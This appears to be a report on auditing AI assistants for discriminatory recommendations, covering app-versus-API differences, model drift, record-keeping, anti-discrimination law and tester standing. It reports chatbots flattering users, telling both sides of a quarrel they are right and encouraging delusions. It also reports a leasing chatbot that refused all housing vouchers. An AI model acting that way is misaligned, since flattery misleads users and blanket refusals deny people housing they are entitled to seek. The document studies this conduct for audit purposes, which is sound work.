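The gap between app and API results can also go in either direction, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results. Klem and Peters described the same quarrel to chatbots from each side and counted how often a chatbot told both people they were in the right. DeepSeek's app did so in 43% of cases and its API in 82%. On most of their other measures, across four companies' models, the apps were more sycophantic than the APIs.

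### Is an API test good enough?

Auditors have good reasons to use APIs. They can fix the model version, send thousands of requests cheaply, and avoid automating a browser, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Testing an app is also slow, but the terms of service are a more serious obstacle than the time. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering their defenses against bots. At that pace, the roofing test with three repetitions per request, which needs 1,152 answers, would take about a day. The 1,645 pairs needed to show that a gap is below five points would take nearly three days.

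A better argument for using the API is that a paired test compares two answers from the same system. If the app adds the same hidden instructions to both halves of the pair, their effect may cancel out. The app and the API could mention a roofing firm at very different rates and still penalize it equally for its owner's name. The comparisons above don't contradict this, because none measured the effect of a name in both the app and the API.

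But the effect might not cancel, for at least two reasons. First, the size of the gap depends on the firm's inclusion rate, as in the swap test, so a different rate in the app means a different gap. Second, the app and the API use different websites. Suppose the app relies on a directory that lists few immigrant-owned roofers, while the API relies on one that lists nearly all of them. A test of real firms through the API would miss most of the disadvantage these roofers face in the app.

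So an API test is good evidence about the API and about products that other companies build on it with similar settings. A gap in the API is a strong reason to look for the same gap in the app, but the absence of a gap is much weaker evidence about the app. A sensible plan is to screen many cues and requests cheaply through the API, then repeat the most important comparison in the app. With inclusion rates of 40% and 30%, the app comparison takes 359 pairs, or about 15 hours at the pace above. Auditors in Europe may eventually have other options, since the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026.

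### Users with a history

A test in a fresh browser shows what the app recommends to someone with no history on it. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and returned the answers. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films and restaurants. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the API. When asked for companies, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% for the real users.

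The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are long out of date. Because the users both had histories and were using the app, their histories may explain only part of the difference. The difference still matters for test design, because a bias against a provider is easier to detect at 35% than at 93%.

Paired tests are hard to run with real users because an auditor can't change a user's sex or ethnicity. If Black and white volunteers are recommended different roofers, their past conversations may be the reason. An auditor can instead create accounts and give them histories. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has AI agents operate such accounts according to written descriptions of users, so researchers can repeat a run with, for example, an older user. An auditor of AI recommendations could create two accounts with the same past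 chats that differ only in the user's name.

Invented users may not resemble real ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated users through the API, and when each request began with a short description of the user, the recommendations varied more than those given to the real accounts. Auditors can base their invented users on real data instead, such as the ChatGPT records that users donated for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the app's memory. They also need several accounts for each condition, because early answers shape what the app stores, and accounts that start out identical can diverge by chance.

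### When the system changes after the test

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) documented a change on Grok's website that did not appear in its API. The researchers asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudoscientific argument for ethnic nationalism from 0 to 100. Around the end of October 2025, Grok's website gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. About a week later, its scores were consistently between 70 and 75. The API averaged 24.8 both times. The researchers found no public documentation of any change.

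Their later rounds show that the API and the app can stop matching after a check finds that they agree. In November 2025, a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In February 2026, it still scored 75 through the API, but 13 of its 15 answers on the website scored 0.

Results from an API can also change over time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested an API model that OpenAI's documentation presents as a way to evaluate ChatGPT's behavior. In long conversations about conspiracies and delusions in October 2025, it showed about ten times as much good behavior, such as pushing back, as bad behavior, such as flattery. In a test that August with the same opening prompts, it had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. Some of the change may come from OpenRouter, the service Kirgis and colleagues used,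 which passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso and colleagues stopped using it after scores obtained through it differed by up to ten points from those obtained through the companies' own APIs.

### The startup-funding audit

Facchini studied how long a paired test's result stays true. Facchini asked models to act as an investor, read a startup's pitch and a short founder profile, and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university changed. The names signaled two genders and six origins, and the universities were elite or ordinary, in three countries. For each pitch, a model judged 216 profiles 25 times each. The full audit consisted of 248,400 calls in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

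The main effect was that models offered more money to founders from elite universities (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) than to founders from Utah, Sussex or Harbin. This happened in all 16 runs on the original pitch. University is not a protected attribute like race or sex, and Facchini does not claim the preference is unfair. The audit is useful because the effect is large and widespread enough to track over time.

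Of the four models in the first round, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same identifier a year later. The audit measured nine effects, in standard deviations of the amount offered: the university's prestige, the founder's sex, five comparisons of origin and two of the university's country. The premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and a premium of 0.30 for French names disappeared. A joint test found that the nine effects had changed as a group (p = 0.005). No single change was significant with names as the unit of inference, so the audit does not establish exactly which effects changed.

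The prompts were identical to the last character, so they can't explain the change. Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain it either, because the elite premium was almost unchanged five weeks after the second round, at 0.38. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it, partly because the version label returned with each answer wasn't saved in the first round.

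Replacement models still favored elite founders, but sometimes in a different way. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and among funded founders it gave them about €30,000 more. For its successor, the gaps were 33 points and about €9,000. An auditor who recorded only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement. Similarly, an agent might name a roofing firm less often but describe it more warmly, and an auditor who recorded only the descriptions would report an improvement.

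Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the companies that served these models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The companies promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model.

| Company | Promised notice | What happened to the audited models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1 |
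| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for the 2025 model |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Older DeepSeek model withdrawn in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog. An auditor who kept using the old name without reading the changelog would have tested Gemini 3.8 Flash without knowing it.

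### What to save and when to test again

An audit result describes one system during one period, and the auditor should word it that way: "In the first week of September, the logged-out ChatGPT app in the Netherlands named the firm in 30% of answers." The records should let someone else check each part of that sentence.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Date, time, location and account type | The answer may depend on all of them |
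| The version label, or a note that the app showed none | Shows whether a later test used the same model |
| The full text of the request and the answer, with its sources | Others can apply a different codebook |
| A screenshot | Shows the layout and links that the user would have seen |
| Settings for search, reasoning and memory | Each can change the answer |
| A hash of every file | Shows that nobody has edited the files since |

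A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. Facchini published the hash of the prompt file so that others can confirm they have the same file. A hash can't show that a file's contents are genuine, since an auditor could invent answers and then hash them. Giving the hashes to an outsider on the day of collection rules out later editing. Saving the data that passed between the browser and the company's servers, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* did, makes answers harder to invent.

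The version label is necessary but not enough to identify the system tested. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026 while its label stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini couldn't say whether the model had changed or varies that much between runs.

Auditors should therefore retest when a company announces a model's retirement, redirects a model name or changes a version label, and also at regular intervals, because some changes are unannounced. If an app shows no version label, an auditor can send a small fixed set of requests every week and rerun the full test if the inclusion rates shift, though the weekly set will catch only large changes.

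The old result is still a good guide to what to test first, as the elite premium shows, but a poor estimate of the gap's present size. Checking whether a ten-point gap still exists takes as many pairs as finding it did. Showing that it has shrunk from ten points to five takes about 2,900 pairs on each date, because both estimates are noisy and the difference between them is small. An auditor who expects a developer to promise a fix should collect that larger sample the first time, since the old system may not be available later.

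## Which laws a proven difference can breach

An auditor who has proved a difference still has to name the law it breaks. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring AI agents to recommend fairly. Existing laws each cover only certain traits, transactions and kinds of business, and they protect users much better than providers.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

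In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a landlord tells only Black callers that an apartment is taken. Disparate impact means using a practice that is not based on the trait but harms one group more than others, without sufficient justification. For example, a landlord who rejects everyone with a criminal record may be liable if the rule excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) lists criminal-history rules, English-only policies and occupancy limits among the practices that enforcers challenge as disparate impact.

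A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows with statistics that it disadvantages a group. The defendant then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If the defendant shows this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less harm.

A paired test is direct evidence of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that an employer discriminates because of sex if changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision. A paired test makes that change and records whether the decision changes.

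The same design reveals little about disparate impact. Suppose a leasing assistant turns away everyone who earns less than three times the rent. A Black tester and a white tester with matching incomes will get the same answer, even if the rule excludes twice as many Black renters as white ones. Matching the testers' incomes hides this disparity because the rule excludes people by income. A test that varied income would reveal the rule, but the auditor would need data on real renters to show whom it excludes.

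Disparate treatment also requires intent, and a developer can object that it never intended its model to react to names. One Supreme Court ruling weakens this objection and another supports it. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), an employer that openly barred women from certain jobs was liable even though it aimed to protect their unborn children, so a harmless motive is no defense to a rule that sorts people by sex. But in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that a state had not adopted a neutral policy in order to disadvantage women, even though it knew the policy would do so.

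An agent that reacts to names falls between these cases because its outcomes depend on race even though nobody wrote a rule about it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications. In 2024 the trial court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. An auditor can strengthen a claim of intent by reporting the gap to the developer and testing again some months later. A developer that keeps selling a system it knows reacts to race can't easily call the reaction an accident, though *Feeney* suggests that knowledge alone may not prove intent.

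### Where the law protects users

Most US discrimination laws apply to landlords, lenders, employers and places such as hotels. If one of these businesses puts a chatbot on its website, it is generally responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is none of these, so only laws that also cover intermediaries apply to it.

| Area | Main federal law | How it could apply to a general assistant |
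|---|---|---|
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | It bars steering and discriminatory statements about homes, and not only by landlords |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Its regulation treats people who regularly refer applicants to lenders as creditors for this purpose |
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | It covers employment agencies, which may not discriminate when they refer people for jobs |
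| Public accommodation | Title II of the same act | It covers hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places, so an assistant that only recommends them is probably outside it |

These extensions are uncertain. The court in *Mobley* rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. Some state laws are broader. California's Unruh Act covers business establishments of every kind, and in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) a state appeals court let a woman sue under it over her claim that Facebook's advertising tools kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex.

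Federal officials have come closest in housing to endorsing the paired test as a definition of discrimination. Trainor (2026), the HUD official in charge of fair housing, wrote to the real estate industry in April 2026 that agents may lawfully discuss crime rates and school quality with clients, and he criticized trade groups for telling their members not to. He argued that steering means treating clients differently because of race, quoting a 1990 appeals court ruling that "steering implies different treatment of testers". On this reading, a broker who sends customers of every race to the same neighborhood isn't steering.

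Under this reading, an AI assistant may give every home buyer the same crime figures, even if they push everyone away from mostly Black areas, but it may not volunteer them only to white buyers. HUD's regulations, which Trainor cites, also prohibit exaggerating a neighborhood's drawbacks or failing to mention its attractions because of race. An auditor can code both from written answers. The National Association of REALTORS's *FAQs on Steering, Crime and Schools* (2026) also says that steering by race, religion or national origin is still banned. The earlier audits in which models suggested different areas to home seekers of different stated races tested for this kind of conduct.

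None of the four areas in the table covers a user who needs a roofer. The remaining federal law is Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute that gives people of all races the same right to make contracts and enjoy their benefits. Users usually accept an assistant's terms of service, which form a contract, so a Black user who gets worse recommendations because of race could argue that the developer denied them part of what it agreed to provide. This theory is largely untested, and it wouldn't cover worse answers based on sex or age.

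### Federal disparate-impact rules in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. As American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out, neither the president nor an agency can repeal a law that Congress passed. The order's effects have therefore varied by area.

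In employment, Title VII expressly provides for disparate-impact claims, and workers can still bring them. But on September 30, 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, but employers will probably use its arguments in court. If judges accepted them, paired tests would become useful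 in disparate-impact cases too, as evidence that intent was likely.

The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its regulation on how to prove them and leave the matter to the courts. In August, it proposed to remove similar provisions that bind organizations it funds. The existing regulations stay in force until HUD issues final rules, and removing them would not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling.

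Credit law has changed the most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. The new version removes disparate impact altogether and narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the ban as now focused on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on the impression a consumer gets. If a lender's chatbot is merely cooler toward Black applicants, an auditor will find it harder to call that unlawful discouragement, even after carefully coding the difference.

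Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and others filed the first in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

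The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* gives three main reasons. The first is that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so liability has no natural limit. The second is that businesses protect themselves by balancing outcomes by race, which is itself discrimination. The third is that the statistics are often poor, because investigators who lack data on race guess it from surnames and addresses.

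Supporters of disparate impact can answer the first two objections by pointing to the limits on such claims. The plaintiff has to show that a specific policy caused the gap, as the Court stressed in *Inclusive Communities*, and a policy with a good justification survives the challenge. The complaint about surnames is fair for many lending cases, but it mostly doesn't apply to paired tests, because the auditor chooses the name and tests how the agent reacts to it, without guessing anyone's race. Auditors will probably still face resistance to their statistics, since the FTC also lists Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, among its "suspect methodologies".

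The federal retreat from disparate impact enforcement may make paired tests more valuable, because they compare how similar people are treated. Husch Blackwell notes in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) that liability for disparate treatment is unchanged, and expects federal enforcement to emphasize intent, pretext and comparisons between similar people.

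State law also remains in force. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. In lending, AFSA, a trade association of lenders, reports in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. An auditor who finds that a neutral rule has unequal effects may therefore have a case in New Jersey but not in Delaware.

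### The chatbot that turned away voucher holders

The best-known discrimination case about a conversational AI concerned a neutral rule. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman, wanted to rent an apartment in Wheeling, Illinois, with a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy for low-income tenants. The leasing chatbot on the property manager's website told her that the voucher would not be accepted. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group near Chicago, which spent more than six months investigating the chatbot's answers at over 100 properties in several states.

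In September 2023 Richardson and Open Communities sued the manager, Harbor Group, and PERQ, which supplied the chatbot. The conversations with the chatbot showed that it refused all vouchers. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) argues that this blanket refusal had a discriminatory impact, because African Americans make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. This argument didn't require showing that the chatbot treated Black and white voucher holders differently.

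The parties settled in January 2024 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. Harbor agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income, and Open Communities gained the right to monitor Harbor for two years and train its employees nationwide (Open Communities, 2024). According to Evanston Now, Harbor also had to report voucher applications and denials in eight states, and PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a bot that automatically denies housing to voucher holders in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing and said they settled only to avoid the cost of litigation. The financial terms are confidential.

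Because the case settled, no court decided whether the refusals were unlawful or whether PERQ was liable as a mere supplier, an issue that has also arisen in litigation over CoreLogic's tenant-screening software. Auditors can still use the decree as a model of what to ask for. It covers PERQ's other clients and requires Harbor to hand over records of real applications, which can reveal unequal effects that test conversations can't.

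A fixed rule of this kind takes very few tests to prove. Suppose an auditor sends pairs of inquiries that differ only in whether the renter has a voucher, and the chatbot always accepts the renter without a voucher and refuses the other. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.063 after five pairs and 0.031 after six. Proving the difference for the roofing agent, with inclusion rates of 40% and 30%, takes 359 pairs. The chatbot also states its reason, while an agent with a tilt never mentions the owner's name.

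If a chatbot follows a fixed rule, a tenth conversation at the same property would add almost nothing, so the auditor should test how widely the rule applies. If the chatbot refused vouchers at each of 100 properties chosen at random from a manager's portfolio, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would refuse them at 97% or more of the properties in the portfolio.

Testers have found similar rules in other software. NFHA's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) reports that the platform Tenant Turner agreed to pay $85,000 after an investigation found that landlords could use it to stop voucher holders from scheduling their own tours. The company had already removed the feature, and it admitted no liability. In Washington, DC, which bans discrimination by source of income, the owners and managers of an apartment building and their leasing contractor, Entrata,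 agreed to pay $235,000. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Resolution in Housing Voucher Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that Entrata must also "hard code" the acceptance of vouchers into its clients' policy documents wherever such a ban applies.

A source-of-income law makes these cases much simpler because the voucher is itself the protected trait. Refusing it is disparate treatment, and the plaintiff needs no figures on race. But these laws also face legal challenges. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HUD Reaffirms* (2026) describes the institute's case against Virginia's law in a federal appeals court, where the institute argues that the law forces landlords into a voluntary program with intrusive inspections.

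### What an excluded provider can claim

Providers have much weaker protection. The publisher of a restaurant guide may leave out any restaurant, and the developer of an assistant may leave out any roofer, unless the reason breaks a specific rule. The main candidates are the rules on race discrimination in contracting, self-preferencing and undisclosed advertising.

Section 1981 is the closest match for an agent that reacts to owners' names. It covers race and ethnic ancestry but not sex, and it forbids only intentional discrimination, so disparate impact isn't enough. The plaintiff must also prove but-for causation, meaning that the loss would not have happened if the plaintiff's race had been different. The Supreme Court settled this in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), after a Black-owned company sued Comcast for refusing to carry its television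 channels. The Court unanimously rejected a lower court's ruling that the case could proceed because race might have played some role in the decision. Title VII has a lower standard, since an employer can violate it if race was one motivating factor among several.

The roofer with a ten-point gap would struggle to meet the but-for standard for one missing recommendation, because the chance that the name caused it may be as low as 14%. Over 1,000 requests, though, she loses about 100 mentions. If one mention in fifty leads to a job, her expected loss is about two jobs, and the chance that she lost at least one is 87%. This is only an argument about probabilities, and a judge may want her to identify the customer. Any contracts she lost would also have been with homeowners, not the developer. Some federal appeals courts allow Section 1981 claims against outsiders who interfere with contracts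 because of race, but she would have to persuade the court that a recommendation counts as interference.

Self-preferencing means favoring one's own products over rivals', as when an assistant recommends its developer's travel service ahead of better ones. US law has no general rule against this. Under the Sherman Act, the plaintiff has to show that the developer has monopoly power and is using it to exclude competitors, and courts rarely require even a monopolist to help its rivals. The FTC's 2023 complaint against Amazon alleges that the company biases its search results toward its own products, but as part of a wider monopoly case.

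EU law is stricter with the largest companies. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping comparison service while demoting competing ones, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The court did not treat all self-preferencing as illegal. It relied on Google's dominance and how Google displayed the results.

The EU's Digital Markets Act removes the need to prove harm to competition in each case. It bars "gatekeepers", large platforms designated by the Commission, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from third parties, and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The act's definition of ranking covers results from virtual assistants, even when only one is presented, so a synthesized answer could qualify. The obligation covers only the services that the Commission has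 designated for each company, so an auditor should first check whether the assistant is part of one.

An auditor can test for self-preferencing by giving two services, for example flight-booking services, identical profiles and swapping their brand names, so that the developer's own brand is attached to each profile equally often. A preference for the brand itself will show up as a difference in how often each brand is recommended. As with owners' names, this test covers only the choice between supplied profiles. It would not detect the conduct in the Google case, which concerned how the search engine ranked and displayed results on its own page.

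The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to the right to non-discrimination. This duty has applied to ChatGPT since its designation in 2026. A strong paired test could show that a company's assessment missed something, but it wouldn't give an individual roofer a right to a recommendation.

Undisclosed advertising is illegal in both the EU and the US. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. In the US, the FTC can treat undisclosed paid placement as deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In 2013 it told search engines that they must distinguish advertising from other results, and that engines that read results aloud should speak the disclosure too.

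The plaintiff or regulator has to prove the payment, and a paired test can't do that. It can show that an assistant favors a brand, but an outsider can't switch the brand's payments on and off. The German-language news audit found that ChatGPT's website favored a publisher with a licensing agreement. This would be unlawful under the EU ban only if the agreement paid for a better position, and a license to use articles does not obviously do so. Deciding whether it did would require contracts and internal documents. Labels may also miss some influence. With the simulated shoppers described earlier, the platform influenced the recommendation through the question it asked, which a label on the final answer would not have disclosed.

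The FTC may extend deception beyond cases involving payment. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy under which companies that distort AI outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers. The proposal also covers "other objectives" that conflict with what users expect, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. A developer that secretly told its assistant to avoid certain firms could fall under this policy. A bias that a model picked up from its training data is harder to cover, because the developer may have had no objective.

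A US developer can argue against all these claims that recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy writers whose work a Chinese search engine had left out of its US results. The court regarded the selection of results as editorial judgment. But in *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into separate columns for men and women. An assistant that sorts commercial offers by the owner's race looks more like the newspaper, because it is helping a customer make a purchase and expresses no view about race. A court that sees an assistant's answer as an opinion could well disagree.

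### When the reason is fewer reviews

Suppose an assistant names minority-owned roofers less often only because they have fewer reviews. It names firms with more than 100 reviews in 50% of answers and other firms in 20%. If 60% of white-owned firms and 30% of minority-owned firms have more than 100 reviews, the average inclusion rates are 38% and 29%, but a test that swaps owners' names will find no gap.

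The auditor should first check whether reviews fully explain the nine-point gap by swapping the owner's name on profiles with many reviews and on profiles with few. If the name matters only when reviews are scarce, the assistant may be judging white-owned firms more favorably when it has little evidence, which is disparate treatment. If the name never matters, the gap raises only a question of disparate impact.

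A roofer who can prove a difference but not intent has almost no federal claim. Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act don't cover her business, and Section 1981 requires intent. New Jersey is the most promising state, since it applies disparate impact to contracting as well as to jobs and housing. The EU's Race Equality Directive forbids indirect discrimination in access to services and to self-employment. Indirect discrimination is a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without an appropriate and necessary reason. It is debatable whether an assistant provides a service to the firms it recommends or only to its users.

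The FTC's objection to disparate impact is strong here because earlier customers, not the assistant, created the difference in reviews. A developer can add that reviews help users avoid bad roofers. But the assistant prolongs the difference, because the firms it names get more customers and so more reviews. The developer's justification also weakens as the number of reviews rises. The restaurants that Ibrahim and Zaki's models favored had several times as many reviews as typical ones but only slightly higher ratings. A rule that ignored reviews beyond the first fifty might protect users about as well and exclude fewer minority-owned firms. An auditor could propose this rule as the less harmful alternative in a jurisdiction that recognizes disparate-impact claims.

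A developer that voluntarily fixes the gap can break the law in doing so. If it raises minority-owned firms in the ranking because of their owners' race, it commits disparate treatment, and Section 1981 protects white owners as well. If it does so without telling users, the FTC might also call the result deceptive. The FTC's proposed policy singles out Colorado, whose revised AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency argues that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could push developers to distort accurate answers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, disputes the FTC's suggestion that companies may be deceiving people by obeying state AI laws. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* describes the policy as a threat to any model that corrects for bias.

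Changing how much reviews count is much safer legally than changing the weight given to race. The fifty-review limit applies to every firm regardless of who owns it, and it makes no answer less accurate. A developer could also disclose the limit in a sentence, which would answer the charge of a hidden objective. Critics might still argue that the developer chose the limit to help minority owners. But under *Feeney* a neutral rule is unlawful only if its purpose was to disadvantage a group, and the developer could defend this one by arguing that extra reviews reveal little about a roofer's work.

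## Who may test and who may sue

An auditor can prove a difference that breaks a rule and still have no right to sue over it. US federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, because Article III of the Constitution limits the courts to actual disputes. A plaintiff must show that she suffered a concrete injury of her own, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. An agent that disfavors a roofer injures the roofer and perhaps the homeowner, but it does not obviously injure the auditor who sent it 359 pairs of requests.

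### The argument for tester standing

In housing, the U.S. Supreme Court removed this obstacle with *Havens Realty v. Coleman*. Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, had two testers ask the same company about apartments on three days in March 1978. Employees told Sylvia Coleman, who is Black, that there were none, and told R. Kent Willis, who is white, that there were vacancies. Coleman asked again in July and got the same answer. She didn't want an apartment. The Court unanimously held that she could sue anyway, and its argument has six steps:

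1. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available.
2. Congress let people sue over this, so everyone has a legal right to truthful information about available housing.
3. The breach of a right created by statute can itself be the injury that Article III requires.
4. The company's employees lied to Coleman because of her race.
5. It makes no difference that she may have expected the lie and had no intention of renting.
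6. So Coleman suffered an injury and may sue.

The Court supported step 5 by comparing two parts of the act. The ban on refusing to rent applies only after a "bona fide offer", but Congress put no such condition on the ban on false statements. Willis could not sue as a tester, because the company had told him the truth.

Coleman still lost her tester claim because she sued too late. The act then allowed 180 days, which Congress later extended to two years. The limit matters for an auditor who spends a year collecting answers.

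### What later cases did to the third step

The third step has been challenged the most. SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) records a 5–4 ruling that only people "concretely harmed" by a credit bureau's breach of the law could seek damages in federal court. TransUnion had wrongly flagged consumers as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members, according to a law firm's summary, *Supreme Court Reaffirms Spokeo's Limitations On Article III Standing*. The 1,853 whose flagged reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the flags, but the other 6,332, whose reports it had not sent out, could not.

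Class members also complained that TransUnion had sent them legally required information in the wrong format. The Court rejected this claim too, for most of them, and had to explain why people in earlier cases could sue over missing information. Harvard Law Review's *Recent Case* lists three differences: the earlier plaintiffs had received no information, the statutes they sued under entitled every member of the public to it, and the TransUnion plaintiffs had shown no "downstream consequences" of the breach.

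Coleman would do well on the first two points. The company gave her false information, which is worse than accurate information in an awkward format, and the Fair Housing Act protects any person. The third is harder, since someone who doesn't want an apartment loses little by hearing that there are none. The Harvard Law Review proposes solving this by treating the discrimination that comes with the false information as the adverse effect. This reading would suit paired tests well. It would let a user sue if an agent gave her worse information because of her race, but not if it gave everyone equally bad information.

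In *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a person has standing to sue a hotel she has no plans to visit over missing accessibility information on its website. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, searched the web from Florida for hotels whose sites didn't say whether they had accessible rooms, and filed over 600 lawsuits in five years. Three federal appeals courts held that she had standing and three held that she did not. The Supreme Court took the case to resolve the split, but Laufer dropped her cases after a lower court suspended one of her lawyers over his dealings with hotels, in an order that an appeals court later vacated. The justices dismissed the case as moot.

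Only Justice Thomas answered the question, and he would have ruled against Laufer. He distinguished her from Coleman, reasoning that the Fair Housing Act creates a right to truthful information while the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids only discrimination. That distinction protects housing testers' right to sue but leaves the right of nearly everyone else who might test an agent open to challenge. Section 1981, which bans race discrimination in contracts, gives no right to information. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let Black testers sue an employer under Title VII but not under Section 1981, because they had never wanted an employment contract. Someone testing an assistant could argue that she does have a contract under its terms of service.

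Recent appeals rulings have further narrowed the idea of informational injury. In *Public Interest Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Simon* (August 28, 2026), a Virginia group had demanded Minnesota's list of registered voters. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and several other states, held that a "purely informational injury" is not concrete, and that any further harm must be of the kind Congress wanted to prevent by requiring disclosure. The group said that it could not scrutinize the list, educate the public or keep its knowledge up to date, and that it had to divert staff, but the court found these claims insufficient.

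The Third and Sixth Circuits had dismissed similar suits by the same group in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review either decision. The Eighth Circuit also notes that the Fourth Circuit used the same test in 2025. This suggests that courts are shifting, because the Fourth Circuit had been one of the three that sided with Laufer.

These cases concerned voter rolls, not testers, and the Eighth Circuit did not discuss *Havens*, which only the Supreme Court can overrule. A Black tester who hears a lie about a vacancy has suffered the kind of harm that Congress wanted to prevent. But a defendant in the Eighth Circuit could argue that she must also show a consequence beyond the lie. A careful auditor would therefore choose volunteers who are really looking for a home, because a lie would then have further consequences for them, whichever standard the court applies.

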